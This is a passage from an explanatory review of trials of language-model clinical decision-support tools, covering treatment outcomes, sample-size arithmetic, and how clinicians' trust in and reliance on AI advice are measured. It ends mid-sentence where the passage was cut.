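Earlier use of the tool may also have contaminated the control group. In the earlier study, about half of the clinicians at 15 of the clinics used the tool until 18 April 2025, and the trial began on 22 April. Judging from these dates, some control officers may have just spent eleven weeks learning from it. If so, the trial partly compared officers who had the tool with officers who had recently stopped using it.

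Randomising whole clinics would have limited contamination further. But with only 16 clinics, the busiest ones or those with the sickest patients could easily have ended up in the same arm by chance.

Cluster randomisation also requires more patients. Researchers multiply the sample size by the design effect, the same correction that applies when one clinician answers several simulated cases:

design effect = 1 + (*m* − 1)*r*

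Here *m* is the number of patients per officer, and *r* (often written ρ) is again the intraclass correlation. Agweyu and colleagues planned for about 90 patients per officer and a design effect of 1.5, which implies an *r* of about 0.006. When each officer sees many patients, a small change in *r* greatly changes the number of patients needed. If *r* were 0.02, the design effect would be 2.8 and the trial would need almost twice as many patients.

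### What changed, and what did not

Treatment failed in 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) whose officer had the tool and in 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) whose officer did not. After adjustment for differences between clinics and between officers, the odds ratio was 0.77 (95% interval 0.55 to 1.08). The adjusted estimate favours the tool but is compatible with no effect.

In absolute terms, the adjusted estimate is five fewer failures per 1,000 patients, with an interval from 13 fewer to one more. Agweyu and colleagues conclude that any benefit is probably modest. That is reasonable, but the favourable end of the interval would be more than a modest benefit, because preventing 13 of about 20 failures per 1,000 patients would remove more than half of them.

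The improvement in the notes was much clearer. The physician panel reviewed 2,000 visits. With the tool, the odds of a better rating were 1.74 times as high for the diagnosis (interval 1.28 to 2.36) and 1.71 times as high for the treatment plan (1.25 to 2.34). But the panel could judge only what the officers had written, so fuller notes may account for part of the gain.

The decisions that researchers could count directly were similar with and without the tool. Among patients with a fever of at least 38°C, 76% received antibiotics with the tool and 79% without it. The researchers also found no clear difference in incorrect malaria prescriptions, or in the diagnosis and treatment of high blood pressure. Some of these groups were small, with only 315 patients in the antibiotic comparison, so the trial could have missed real improvements.

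Average spending on antibiotics was $3.71 per patient with the tool and $3.85 without it, an adjusted saving of 15 cents (interval 4 to 25). The saving was larger than the 4 cents per patient it cost to run the model, but the researchers chose this comparison after the trial, and the 4 cents does not include software, training or technical support. Patients in the two arms were equally satisfied, and the median consultation took 11 minutes in both.

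Independent reviewers attributed no deaths or hospital admissions to the tool. There were 14 of these events with the tool and 17 without it, an adjusted odds ratio of 0.77 with an interval of 0.30 to 1.94. The data are therefore consistent with anything from a large reduction in the odds to nearly a doubling. Agweyu and colleagues call the tool safe in their summary, but they caution in their discussion that the trial could not establish equal safety.

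### How raw and adjusted results can point in opposite directions

The raw failure rate was slightly higher with the tool, with an odds ratio of 1.08. After adjustment, the odds ratio was 0.77, which means the odds of failure were lower with the tool. An invented example with two clinics shows how adjustment can reverse the direction of a result.

| | Failures without the tool | Failures with the tool |
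|---|---|---|
| Clinic with sicker patients | 40 of 1,000 (4%) | 90 of 3,000 (3%) |
| Clinic with healthier patients | 30 of 3,000 (1%) | 8 of 1,000 (0.8%) |
| Both clinics together | 70 of 4,000 (1.75%) | 98 of 4,000 (2.45%) |

The tool does better in each clinic but worse overall, because most of its patients came from the clinic where failures were common. Comparing patients within the same clinic removes this distortion.

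In the Penda trial, the split of patients between officers with the tool and officers without it varied widely by clinic. At Zimmerman, officers with the tool saw 1,088 patients and officers without it saw 401. At Pipeline the numbers were 90 and 585, and at Kawangware 329 and 24. Agweyu and colleagues do not explain the reversal. It could have arisen because failures were more common at clinics where most patients saw an officer with the tool, but this is an inference. A few busy officers with many failures could also have raised the raw failure rate in the tool's arm.

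The researchers randomised officers in small blocks to keep the arms equal in size, but they do not describe doing this separately within each clinic. Such stratification would probably have spread the patients more evenly.

The adjusted result is the better guide because it accounts for differences between clinics and officers. Still, when adjustment reverses a result, the conclusion depends heavily on the statistical model. The estimates for 14 of the 16 clinics favoured the tool, but these are not 14 independent confirmations, because the statistical model behind them pulls each clinic's estimate towards the overall average.

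### How many patients would have been enough

To calculate a sample size, researchers have to assume how often the outcome occurs without the tool and how often it will occur with it. They also choose the power, which is the probability of detecting the assumed effect if it is real. With 80% power and the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance, the calculation is:

patients per arm = 7.85 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] ÷ (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

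Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the rates without and with the tool, and 7.85 comes from the chosen power and threshold. Agweyu and colleagues assumed that treatment failures would fall from 2% to 1%. The sum in square brackets is 0.0196 + 0.0099 = 0.0295, and the squared difference is 0.0001, so each arm needs about 2,300 patients.

Multiplying by the design effect of 1.5 raises this to about 3,500. If researchers expect to lose 10% of patients, they divide by 0.9, which gives about 3,900 per arm, or 7,700 in total. The trial's target was somewhat higher, at 9,000 patients from 100 officers with about 90 patients each.

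The failure rate in the control arm was 2.0%, as the sample size calculation had assumed, although Agweyu and colleagues partly blame the wide interval on a lower rate than they expected. The calculation was optimistic in assuming that the tool would halve the number of failures. If the tool's true effect is an odds ratio of 0.77, failures would fall from 2% to about 1.55%. The same formula then gives a sample size of about 13,000 patients per arm, or 40,000 in total after allowing for clustering.

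Deaths and hospital admissions, which affected about 0.37% of patients in the control arm, need even larger trials. To detect a tool that prevented a quarter of them, lowering the rate to about 0.28%, a trial would need about 59,000 patients per arm before allowing for clustering or missing patients. In a trial of 10,000 patients, that reduction would mean about five fewer events, a difference that could easily be lost in random variation. Two independent academics ran simulations for the Penda investigators and also concluded that detecting a modest difference would take more than 100,000 patients. The investigators decided not to extend the trial.

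### Missing patients and other limits

Before the main analysis, the researchers removed 889 patients who had agreed to take part. Of these, 570 had seen officers who had not consented to the trial, 306 had seen officers from both arms, and 13 could not be matched to a record. The researchers later excluded another 254 patients who had seen several officers from the same arm.

They call their main analysis "intention-to-treat", which normally means analysing all patients in the arm to which they were assigned, whatever happened next. When patients are excluded after randomisation, the two arms may no longer be comparable. Here, the last exclusion at least removed similar numbers from both arms, 130 patients from one and 124 from the other.

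The researchers lost contact with more patients in the tool's arm (61) than in the control arm (29). Together, these were about 1% of all patients, but only 2% of all patients had a treatment failure, so a few unrecorded failures could shift the result.

The clinics may also have had little room to improve, because Penda already audits its clinicians and gives them feedback. The same tool might help more in a public or rural clinic without such checks. Fourteen days is too short to detect some benefits, such as those of better blood pressure control. GPT-4o is now an old model, and the investigators describe the results as a benchmark for its time. OpenAI gave Penda computing credits and technical advice for developing the tool but had no role in the trial.

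### The earlier study at Penda

The trial followed a larger quality-improvement study in the same network. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness et al., 2025) compared 57 clinicians who had the tool with 49 who did not, across 39,849 visits. Penda had effectively randomised which clinicians in each clinic got the tool. A panel of 108 physicians, who did not know which clinicians had it, looked for errors in the notes from 5,666 visits.

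In the main study period, clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors (interval 7 to 24) and 13% fewer treatment errors (7 to 18) than those without it. The improvement was smaller in the first month, before Penda began coaching clinicians and showing them how they compared with their peers. The 13% reduction in treatment errors therefore reflects both the tool and the coaching. Clinicians with the tool also spent longer on each visit, a median of 16.4 minutes compared with 13.0.

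The ratings were not very consistent. When two physicians rated the same visit, their kappa for whether it contained a treatment error was only 0.22. This disagreement adds noise but does not by itself favour either arm. Notes written with the tool were also longer, which may have influenced the raters. When language models rated the visits, the fall in treatment errors was larger, at 19% to 22%. Korom and colleagues suggest that this may be because clinicians in the arm with the tool had revised their notes after a language model checked them, in effect tailoring them to a similar rater.

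About a week after the visit, 3.8% of patients in the arm with the tool and 4.3% in the arm without it said they were not feeling better. This difference could easily be due to chance, and Penda reached only about 40% of patients by phone. The reported results imply that raters found a treatment error in more than half of the visits without the tool, yet more than 95% of the patients reached said they felt better. Either most of these errors did little harm within a week, or the calls could not detect the harm.

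Patients' later behaviour may be a misleading measure of the quality of care. Of the patients whom raters judged to have received inappropriate medicines, 7.9% sought care outside Penda, compared with 12.3% of those who received only appropriate medicines. Korom and colleagues suspect that patients were satisfied when they got the drugs they wanted, whether or not they needed them. A tool that stopped unnecessary antibiotics could therefore appear to make care worse.

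OpenAI funded the study and took part in the analysis. The study's results agree with those of the independent trial where the two overlap. In both, experts preferred the notes written with the tool, and neither detected a clear difference in patients' health.

### When the judge has also examined the patient

Both Penda studies relied on experts who read notes. In *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?*, Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2026) asked whether physicians who had examined the patient would reach the same verdict. At two clinics in Kano, Nigeria, 21 community health workers with three-year diplomas saw patients and drafted care plans, which they could revise after receiving comments from a language model.

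A physician next examined the same patient independently and provided the actual treatment, so the model's advice never affected anyone's care. The researchers offered laboratory tests for malaria, urinary tract infection and anaemia to patients with relevant symptoms. After seeing the results, the physician rated the health worker's original and revised plans without knowing which was which. Three academic physicians who had not met the patients also reviewed some of the written notes.

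After the advice, the health workers changed their prescriptions for 54% of patients and their diagnoses for 41%, and they overwhelmingly found the advice helpful. The academic physicians also preferred the revised plans. But the physicians who had examined the patients saw little or no improvement, and the revised plans were no closer to these physicians' own plans. The health workers also dropped some malaria tests that would have been negative, but added tests for urinary infection and anaemia that were negative. They did not detect significantly more disease.

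A reader who has only the notes can check whether a plan fits the recorded symptoms, but not whether the health worker missed one. Missing information explains only part of the result, though. When the researchers gave the model the symptoms recorded by the physician, its advice improved, but this closed only a small part of the gap between the health workers' plans and the physicians'.

The study has weaknesses. The health workers knew that their plans would not be used, and they said they would normally have referred 77% of these patients to a physician. In the early weeks, a labelling error meant that the physicians always saw the original plan first, so the researchers used only 491 of the 660 visits for the ratings. The physicians who examined the patients can also be wrong. Because nobody acted on the revised plans, the study can't show whether patients would have recovered sooner.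 Still, it gives a strong reason to doubt that better-rated notes always mean better care.

### A chatbot that sees the patient first

Tao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, tested a different way to save clinicians' time. At two busy hospitals in western China, patients used a chatbot called PreA while waiting to see a specialist. The chatbot asked about their symptoms and wrote a report, with possible diagnoses and suggested tests, that the specialist read before the consultation.

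The trial included 2,069 patients and 111 specialists. The researchers randomly assigned individual patients to use PreA alone, to use it with help from staff, or to see the specialist without it. Consultations averaged 3.1 minutes for patients who used PreA alone and 4.4 minutes for those who did not use it, a 29% reduction (interval 23 to 35). Help from staff made no clear difference.

This helps a crowded hospital, but it did not save patients time overall. They spent about 3.5 minutes with the chatbot, so their total time answering questions rose from 4.4 minutes to 6.6. Specialists knew which patients had used PreA and may have adjusted their pace.

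Specialists rated the PreA reports 3.7 out of 5 for helpfulness, compared with 1.7 for the control reports. The control reports contained only the patient's age and sex, so this difference is weak evidence of how good the PreA reports were. Patients who used PreA also rated ease of communication higher, at 4.0 compared with 3.4 in the control arm, but they knew which arm they were in.

Tao and colleagues then tested whether PreA had changed the specialists' notes. They took 576 notes from consultations with PreA and 300 from consultations without it, and trained a classifier, a program that sorts items into groups, to tell them apart. They measured its success on notes it had not seen with an F1 score, which combines two quantities. Precision is the share of notes labelled "PreA" that really came from PreA consultations, and recall is the share of real PreA notes that the classifier found:

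F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

The classifier scored 0.57, about the same as tossing a coin for each note. Roughly two thirds of the notes came from PreA consultations, so coin tosses would have a precision of about 0.66 and a recall of 0.5. The researchers also compared the numbers of diagnoses, tests and treatments and found no clear differences.

Tao and colleagues see this as strong evidence that specialists did not just copy the chatbot. The design made copying difficult, though, because specialists read the report on the patient's phone and could not paste it into the record. Many notes also had blank sections, and a classifier trained on a few hundred notes could miss subtle changes. If the notes did not change, the trial also provides no evidence that PreA improved specialists' decisions. The trial measured time and experience, and did not follow patients to see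 whether they recovered.

### What other clinical studies add

In October, Schaekermann (2026) announced in *Study in The Lancet suggests AI could improve patient-physician relationships* that Google had also tested AMIE, a conversational system, in a primary care clinic. *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (Live Well News, 2026) reports that physicians watched every conversation and never had to stop one for safety reasons, though they corrected or added to as many as six. The study took place at one hospital and had no comparison group, so it can show that such conversations are feasible under close supervision, but not whether patients or physicians did better than they would have without AMIE.

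Taj, Osman and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine*, searched for comparative studies of all kinds of AI decision support in adult medicine up to May 2026. They found nine, and the only one with a language model used simulated cases. Measures of care such as the time to antibiotics improved consistently across the nine, but there was limited evidence that patients benefited. In a randomised trial, unlike in the language-model trials, an alert based on AI analysis of electrocardiograms (recordings of the heart's electrical activity) reduced deaths, mainly among patients the algorithm had marked as high-risk.

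### Which outcome should come first

Before a trial begins, researchers choose one primary outcome and base the sample size on it. For a drug that lowers blood pressure, the choice is fairly obvious. But a general-purpose tool may prevent an unnecessary antibiotic for one patient and prompt a pregnancy test for the next, so measuring its effect on a single disease would not capture its full value. Agweyu and colleagues describe the choice of primary outcome for such tools as an open question.

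One option is a process measure, which records what clinicians did, such as whether they chose the right treatment. Clinicians control these decisions directly, so a change in them is easier to detect than a change in patient outcomes, which also depend on the disease, the patient's home conditions and whether the patient takes the medicine. Waiting for a trial large enough to detect a reduction in deaths could mean withholding a useful tool for years.

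The argument depends on better processes leading to better health. That link is well established for some decisions, such as giving effective antibiotics promptly for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It is much weaker when the measure is an expert's opinion that a note describes an appropriate plan. In Nigeria, experts' ratings of the notes improved, but the judgements of physicians who had examined the patients barely changed. Researchers who had collected only the experts' ratings would have concluded that the tool worked.

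Patient outcomes are closer to what matters, but they aren't necessarily better measures. A patient may return to a clinic because treatment failed or because the clinician sensibly asked them to come back if symptoms persisted. The Penda trial's primary outcome, treatment failure, included missed diagnoses and inappropriate prescriptions, which are process failures, so it combined outcome and process measures.

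The most convincing process measures do not depend on how well the clinician writes. For example, researchers can count malaria drugs given to patients with negative tests, or have a second clinician examine a random sample of patients. These measures can support a claim that decisions improved if researchers choose them in advance and include the tool's likely harms, such as unnecessary tests. To claim that patients are healthier, researchers still need to measure patient outcomes. This is easier if they enroll people at higher risk, among whom serious events are common enough to measure.

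A trial of 100,000 patients may also be more practical than it sounds, since Korom and colleagues report that Penda alone handles about 400,000 visits a year. The difficulty is learning what happened to patients afterwards, because Penda's routine phone calls reached fewer than half of them and its records may miss deaths and admissions elsewhere. A health system that could link clinic visits to hospital and death records could randomise clinicians as it introduced a tool and follow far more patients than research assistants could phone.

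## Trust and reliance

How much a tool helps depends on whether clinicians follow its advice when it is right and ignore it when it is wrong. Researchers often ask clinicians whether they trust a tool, which is easier to find out but is not the same as whether they can tell good advice from bad when they use it.

Trust is a clinician's expectation that a tool's advice is good. Reliance is what the clinician does with the advice, whether adopting, adapting or rejecting it. Trustworthiness depends on how good the tool's advice actually is for a given task, whatever its users think of it. A tool may be trustworthy for common infections in adults but not for drug doses in newborns.

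Clinicians may rely on a tool without trusting it, or the reverse. A clinical officer with forty patients waiting may copy treatment plans from a tool he considers mediocre because he has no time to work out his own. His colleague may tell everyone that the tool is excellent but never open it, because she feels sure of her diagnoses. Neither his use of the tool nor her praise is evidence of whether it is good. In *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023) make the same point about a bank adviser, whom a customer may distrust and still follow, or trust and still overrule on a particular decision.

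Published studies don't always separate trust from reliance. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments on people deciding with AI advice. They explain that researchers use "perceived trust" for what users report and "demonstrated trust" for how users behave. Demonstrated trust is close to what other researchers call reliance, so when a paper reports that trust rose, readers need to check whether the researchers measured opinions or decisions.

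People's stated willingness to rely on an AI system is only loosely related to how often they follow its advice. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people who scored higher on a questionnaire about this willingness followed the system's advice more often, with a correlation of 0.425. The scores therefore accounted for about 18% (0.425 squared) of the variation in how often people followed the advice. People who made more use of the underlying evidence tended to report less willingness to rely on the system.

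### How researchers measure trust

Researchers usually measure trust with a short questionnaire. Schemmer and colleagues asked people to rate four statements from 1 to 7, including "In my opinion, the AI is trustworthy". Answers to the four were highly consistent with each other, which suggests that the statements measure a single attitude but doesn't show that this attitude predicts behaviour. Another of the statements, "I trust the AI to keep my best interests in mind", would need rewording for a clinical tool because the interests at stake are the patient's.

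Their experiment suggests that a trust questionnaire can miss a change in how people use advice. They recruited 200 people online to judge whether hotel reviews were genuine, with advice from an AI system. Half of them also saw which words had influenced the system. Average trust was almost identical in the two groups, at 4.40 with the highlighted words and 4.45 without them. But when people had first answered wrongly and the advice was right, those who saw the highlighted words switched 39% of the time, compared with 30% for the others. This difference was at the edge of statistical significance, and the participants were not clinicians.

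A questionnaire at the end of a study also produces one score for the whole tool, although a clinician may rate some answers highly and others poorly. Researchers can instead ask clinicians to rate individual answers. In *Do I Trust the AI?*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) had 37 physicians judge written analyses of nine cases. Each case had nine analyses, six by language models and three by physicians with different levels of expertise. The judges scored each analysis on seven qualities and ranked all nine.

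A high rank was most closely tied to clinical acceptability, which covers whether a physician could act on the analysis and whether it showed awareness of the risks. The logic of the questions put to the patient came next, then the accuracy of the diagnosis. The judges' comments help explain this order. One judge objected that a model had recommended large amounts of fluid for a patient with kidney injury after heart failure, whose heart could not have coped. Another noted that a model had suggested tuberculosis but not the tests that would confirm it.

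The physicians generally thought more highly of models that scored higher on a diagnostic benchmark, though gains at the top of the benchmark seemed to matter less. With only six models, the shape of that relationship is uncertain. Agreement among the physicians ranged from 0.39 to 0.67 depending on the case, on a scale where 0 means no agreement and 1 means identical rankings. Their scores for individual qualities differed most on three cases involving rare conditions, where a clinician might most want advice.

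These ratings measure how good an answer looks to a physician who doesn't have to act on it. The judges could also see a reference answer beside each analysis, which clinicians don't have when treating a patient. The study shows what physicians value in an answer, but not whether they would have followed it.

### What clinicians at Penda said and did

Interviews can reveal reasons that a score does not show. *Mixed-methods evaluation of clinician experiences and adoption patterns* (Obong'o, Njenga and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 42 staff at Penda Health, including 26 clinical officers, about an early version of its tool, which gave advice only when clinicians pressed a button. Some recalled being sceptical at first, or afraid that the tool would replace them. Their confidence grew with training, support from colleagues and improvements to the software.

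Advice that didn't suit Kenya weakened that confidence. The tool sometimes suggested drugs that were unavailable there or treatment that differed from national protocols, and it mistook a local cough syrup for an antibiotic. Developers can act on specific complaints like these, but they couldn't tell what to fix from an average trust score of 4.4.

Some of the clinicians interviewed were also enthusiastic about the tool but left it closed. Clinicians often skipped it when a case looked familiar, and Obong'o and colleagues concluded that overconfidence kept some from asking for help they could have used. System logs show that clinicians used the tool in 4% of visits at the start of the eight-month study and 47% by the end. Interviews can't provide these figures, and employees may also be polite about a tool their employer built, even though the interviewers came from an outside organisation,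 PATH.

Penda's software let clinicians give each response a thumbs up or thumbs down. They rated 31% of responses, and 99.5% of those ratings were positive, but the ratings did not reflect how clinicians used the advice. In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, physicians reviewed records from three months of the same period and judged that clinicians had acted on 22% of the tool's beneficial advice and 58% of its harmful advice.

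The 58% figure may overstate how often clinicians relied on the tool, because the reviewers counted harmful advice as followed if it appeared in the final note. A later audit of the most serious cases found that most involved omissions, such as the tool endorsing a wrong treatment that the clinician had already written down. A clinician who kept such a treatment may have relied on the tool or may simply not have changed their mind. To measure reliance, researchers need cases in which the clinician and the tool initially disagree.

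### First answer, advice, final answer

Researchers usually measure reliance by comparing each clinician's answer before seeing the advice with their answer afterward. Schemmer and colleagues took this approach from psychological research on how people use advice and based two measures on it.

Both measures use only cases where the clinician's first answer was right and the tool's advice was wrong, or the reverse. When the two agree, nobody can tell from the final answer whether the clinician relied on the tool. When both are wrong, a clinician who ends up with the right answer must have found it some other way.

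| First answer | Advice | Clinician ends up right | Clinician ends up wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | Adopted good advice | Under-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Rejected bad advice | Over-reliance |

Relative AI reliance, or RAIR, is the success rate in the first row. Relative self-reliance, or RSR, is the success rate in the second:

RAIR = cases where the clinician switched to the right answer ÷ all cases where the clinician was first wrong and the tool right

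RSR = cases where the clinician kept the right answer ÷ all cases where the clinician was first right and the tool wrong

Appropriate reliance means adopting advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. Perfect reliance would put both relative AI reliance (RAIR) and relative self-reliance (RSR) at 100%. A clinician who copies every answer has a RAIR of 100% and an RSR of 0%, while one who ignores the tool has a RAIR of 0% and an RSR of 100%.

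Average accuracy does not show this difference. Suppose two clinicians each diagnose 100 cases and get 70 right at first. In 20 cases they are wrong and the tool is right, and in ten they are right and the tool is wrong. The first clinician accepts ten of the 20 good suggestions and rejects all ten bad ones, so her RAIR is 50% and her RSR is 100%. The second accepts every suggestion, which corrects 20 answers and makes ten right answers wrong. Both finish with 80 right answers, but only the second has given ten patients a wrong diagnosis they would not have received without the tool.

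Simpler measures of reliance lose information too. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) includes the "switch fraction", the share of disagreements in which a person changes to the system's answer. Excluding cases where the person and the system were both wrong, the switch fraction would be 33% for the first clinician and 100% for the second. It distinguishes these two, but a clinician who accepted ten bad suggestions and no good ones would score 33%, the same as the first.

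### A worked example from dermatology

The dermatology study by Chanda and colleagues used this procedure with 46 physicians, who each answered 16 multiple-choice questions. Their tool, CORA, searches guidelines and a textbook and answers with the passages it used. Each physician recorded an answer before seeing CORA's. After marking whether each cited passage supported CORA's answer, they decided whether to change their own, without being told whether CORA was right.

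The published counts for the 736 decisions are detailed enough to show where the 110 corrected errors and 23 lost right answers came from:

| First answer | CORA's answer | Decisions | Ended right | Ended wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | 171 | 110 | 61 |
| Right | Wrong | 48 | 31 | 17 |
| Right | Right | 473 | 467 | 6 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 44 | 0 | 44 |

When the physicians' first answer was wrong and the advice was right, they switched to the right answer in 110 of 171 cases (RAIR 64.3%, 95% interval 56.9 to 71.4). When their first answer was right and the advice was wrong, they kept their answer in 31 of 48 cases (RSR 64.6%, 51.0 to 78.4). The two rates add up to about 129%. Following advice at random would give about 100%, so the physicians used some judgement. But they still rejected more than a third of the advice that would have corrected them, and accepted a similar share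 of the advice that would have misled them.

The table also shows why it matters to exclude cases of agreement. CORA was right in 644 decisions, and the physicians' final answer was right in 577 of these (90%). But in 467 of the 577, the physician had already been right before seeing CORA's advice, so the 90% does not measure how well physicians used good advice.

### When a citation seems to support the answer

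Chanda and colleagues then split the decisions by whether the physician thought that at least one cited passage supported CORA's answer.

| Physician's view of the citations | RAIR | RSR |
|---|---|---|
| At least one supports the answer | 93 of 121 (76.9%) | 8 of 23 (34.8%) |
| None supports the answer | 17 of 50 (34.0%) | 23 of 25 (92.0%) |

Physicians who saw supporting passages accepted far more of CORA's correct advice, but they also gave up their own correct answer in 15 of the 23 cases where CORA was wrong. Chanda and colleagues suggest that physicians did not reliably notice when a passage was about the right disease or drug but lacked the evidence to settle the question.

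Physicians still had reason to give weight to the citations. CORA was right on 92.9% of the questions where most raters saw support, compared with 65.8% of the others. The cue was probably so persuasive when it misled because it was usually helpful.

The 92% in the bottom row is also less impressive than it looks, because physicians who saw no support rejected most of the right suggestions too. CORA was right in 50 of these 75 disagreements and the physicians in 25. By resisting CORA's suggestions, the physicians kept 23 right answers but left 33 errors in place.

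The researchers did not randomise whether the passages supported CORA's answer. Each physician judged this after seeing the answer, and those who already found it convincing may have read the passages more generously. Some questions may also have been harder, leaving physicians unsure of their first answers and less able to judge the passages. Either explanation could produce the same pattern without the citations causing it. The low RSR also rests on only 23 decisions, with an interval from 17% to 53%. A firmer test would randomly attach good, irrelevant or no citations to right and wrong answers, as Chanda and colleagues propose.

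### From reliance to accuracy

RAIR and RSR describe behaviour, but their effect on accuracy depends on how often each kind of disagreement arises. Let *a* be the share of all decisions in which the clinician is first wrong and the tool right, and *b* the share in which the clinician is first right and the tool wrong. The clinician gains a right answer in a fraction RAIR of the first group and loses one in a fraction 1 − RSR of the second. So:

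net gain = *a* × RAIR − *b* × (1 − RSR)

In the dermatology study, *a* is 171 ÷ 736, or 23.2%, and *b* is 48 ÷ 736, or 6.5%. The gain from good advice is 23.2 × 0.643, or 14.9 percentage points. The loss from bad advice is 6.5 × 0.354, or 2.3 points. The formula predicts a net gain of 12.6 points, and the observed gain was 11.8 points.

The difference of 0.8 percentage points comes from six of the 736 decisions, in which the physician and CORA were both right at first but the physician ended up wrong. The formula assumes that physicians never abandon an answer the tool agrees with. It also ignores cases where a physician finds the right answer after both were wrong, but there were none here. The counts don't show why the six answers changed. The changes could have been slips, or second thoughts prompted by the cited passages.

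The next table applies the formula to more and less accurate tools. It assumes that clinicians get 70% of cases right on their own and that the tool's mistakes are unrelated to theirs. For a tool that is 90% accurate, for example, *a* is 30% × 90%, or 27%, and *b* is 70% × 10%, or 7%. One column sets both RAIR and RSR at 65%, close to the overall results in dermatology. The last column uses a RAIR of 77% and an RSR of 35%, like those of the physicians who saw supporting citations.

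| Tool's accuracy | *a* | *b* | Net gain in points, RAIR 65% and RSR 65% | Net gain in points, RAIR 77% and RSR 35% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 28.5% | 3.5% | +17.3 | +19.7 |
| 90% | 27% | 7% | +15.1 | +16.2 |
| 80% | 24% | 14% | +10.7 | +9.4 |
| 70% | 21% | 21% | +6.3 | +2.5 |
| 60% | 18% | 28% | +1.9 | −4.3 |
| 50% | 15% | 35% | −2.5 | −11.2 |

A tool that is no more accurate than the clinicians can still help them, because it makes different mistakes from theirs and they catch some of its mistakes. When the tool is more than about 85% accurate, the clinicians who accept more of its advice do better on average, even though they resist only a third of the bad advice. Below that level, the more selective clinicians do better.

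These figures assume that clinicians' behaviour stays the same, but real clinicians would probably grow warier of a tool that was wrong half the time. The formula also gives every answer equal weight. In dermatology, physicians corrected nearly five errors for each right answer they lost, so the benefit would disappear if a lost answer did about five times as much harm as a corrected one prevented. That could happen if the lost answers were mostly missed cancers and the corrected ones mostly harmless rashes.

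As tools improve, RSR also becomes harder to measure. With a 95% accurate tool and clinicians like these, 736 decisions would include only about 26 in which the clinician was right and the tool was wrong. Researchers who want a precise figure usually have to add wrong advice on purpose. Schemmer and colleagues used a system that was normally 86% accurate, but chose the reviews so that it was wrong on half of them.

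### How much reliance is appropriate

People can seldom reach 100% on both RAIR and RSR, because some wrong advice looks exactly like right advice. Schemmer and colleagues point out that if a tool's errors have no recognisable pattern and the tool is better than the person on average, the person does best by always following it. That person's RSR would be zero, even though nobody could have done better with the same information. A low RSR can therefore mean either that clinicians checked carelessly or that the errors were undetectable.

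*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) defines reliance as the probability that a person follows the advice, and treats the ability to tell cases apart as a separate matter. It compares people's results with those of an ideal decision-maker facing the same task, and measures two losses separately, one from following advice too often or too rarely and the other from failing to tell good advice from bad.

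The dermatology study allows a rough version of this comparison. If the physicians had copied CORA every time, they would have been right in 644 of 736 decisions, or 87.5%, compared with the 82.6% they achieved. Always choosing correctly between their own answer and CORA's would have raised this to 94%. Always following CORA would therefore have added about five percentage points, and recognising its mistakes another six and a half. But the physicians had no feedback on CORA's accuracy, so they could hardly have known that copying it would improve their own. The 94% also depends on hindsight, and an ideal decision-maker with the same information might fall well short of it.

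Researchers also disagree about when reliance counts as appropriate. Schemmer and colleagues require complementarity, meaning that the person and the tool together must outperform either alone. The dermatologists did not meet this standard, since CORA alone was more accurate than they were with its help. Chanda and colleagues still call their reliance appropriate, because RAIR and RSR were both above half. A study can avoid this disagreement by reporting the two rates, with the number of cases behind each, instead of judging whether the reliance was appropriate.

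### How the procedure can change the result

Asking clinicians for a first answer may change the behaviour that researchers want to measure. A clinician who has committed to a diagnosis may defend it, which would lower RAIR and raise RSR. Writing the diagnosis down may also make the clinician think harder and so prepare them to judge the advice better. In a clinic, the advice often arrives before the clinician has settled on a diagnosis.

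Clinicians who know that advice is coming may also try less hard at first, as the kidney-disease trial suggested, and make errors they would normally avoid. Correcting those errors after seeing the advice raises RAIR and the apparent gain, even though the final decision is no better than usual. A comparison arm that never sees the advice keeps this from inflating the estimated gain, but it can't show how clinicians would have relied on the tool if they hadn't been asked for a first answer.

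Like the orthopaedic study, the dermatology study had no group that answered twice without advice, so some corrections may have come from the second look. However, in all 44 decisions where both the physician and CORA were initially wrong, the final answer was also wrong, which suggests that a second look was rarely enough by itself. But the wrong advice may have discouraged physicians from reconsidering. Physicians also had to rate every cited passage, which made them read more closely than a busy clinician would, and they could not consult other sources.

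There is little evidence on these effects in medicine. Of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 had participants answer, receive advice and then give a final answer, and 20 recruited novices. Most of what researchers know about RAIR and RSR therefore comes from people without expertise in the task.

The two formulas are also harder to apply to clinical decisions than to multiple-choice questions, because clinicians often adapt advice, for example by accepting the suggested drug but changing the dose. In the review of Penda's records, clinicians had fully adopted harmful advice in 25 cases and partly adopted it in 42. To calculate RAIR and RSR for a treatment plan, researchers have to break it into decisions that can be right or wrong, such as whether to prescribe an antibiotic, and score each one.

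Finally, both measures cover only the cases in which the clinician saw the advice. If a tool adds 12 percentage points of accuracy when clinicians open it, and they open it for 47% of patients, it adds fewer than six points overall. The overall gain would be higher if they opened it mainly for cases they found difficult, and lower if, as the Penda interviews suggest, some clinicians skipped it when they were confident but wrong. Researchers can check for these patterns by logging every visit and having experts review a sample of those in which the clinician didn't open the tool.

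## Whether clinicians catch wrong advice

Automation bias is the tendency to accept automated advice without enough checking, even when other evidence contradicts it. *Augmentation or erosion?* recounts that aviation researchers described it first and medical researchers later found it among users of clinical software. It can lead clinicians to act on a wrong suggestion (an error of commission) or to miss something because the tool did not mention it (an error of omission).

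Clinicians can also repeat a tool's mistake for other reasons. Bihorac (2026), in *When you work with intelligent machines, who gets to name the diagnosis first?*, describes a written case from a trial in Pakistan. A 55-year-old woman has trouble swallowing, drooping eyelids and weakness that worsens during the day. Her blood contains antibodies associated with myasthenia gravis, a treatable disease that disrupts the signals from nerves to muscles. The tool suggested amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a fatal nerve disease, and cited a muscle test that was not in the case. A physician might write "ALS" for any of these reasons:

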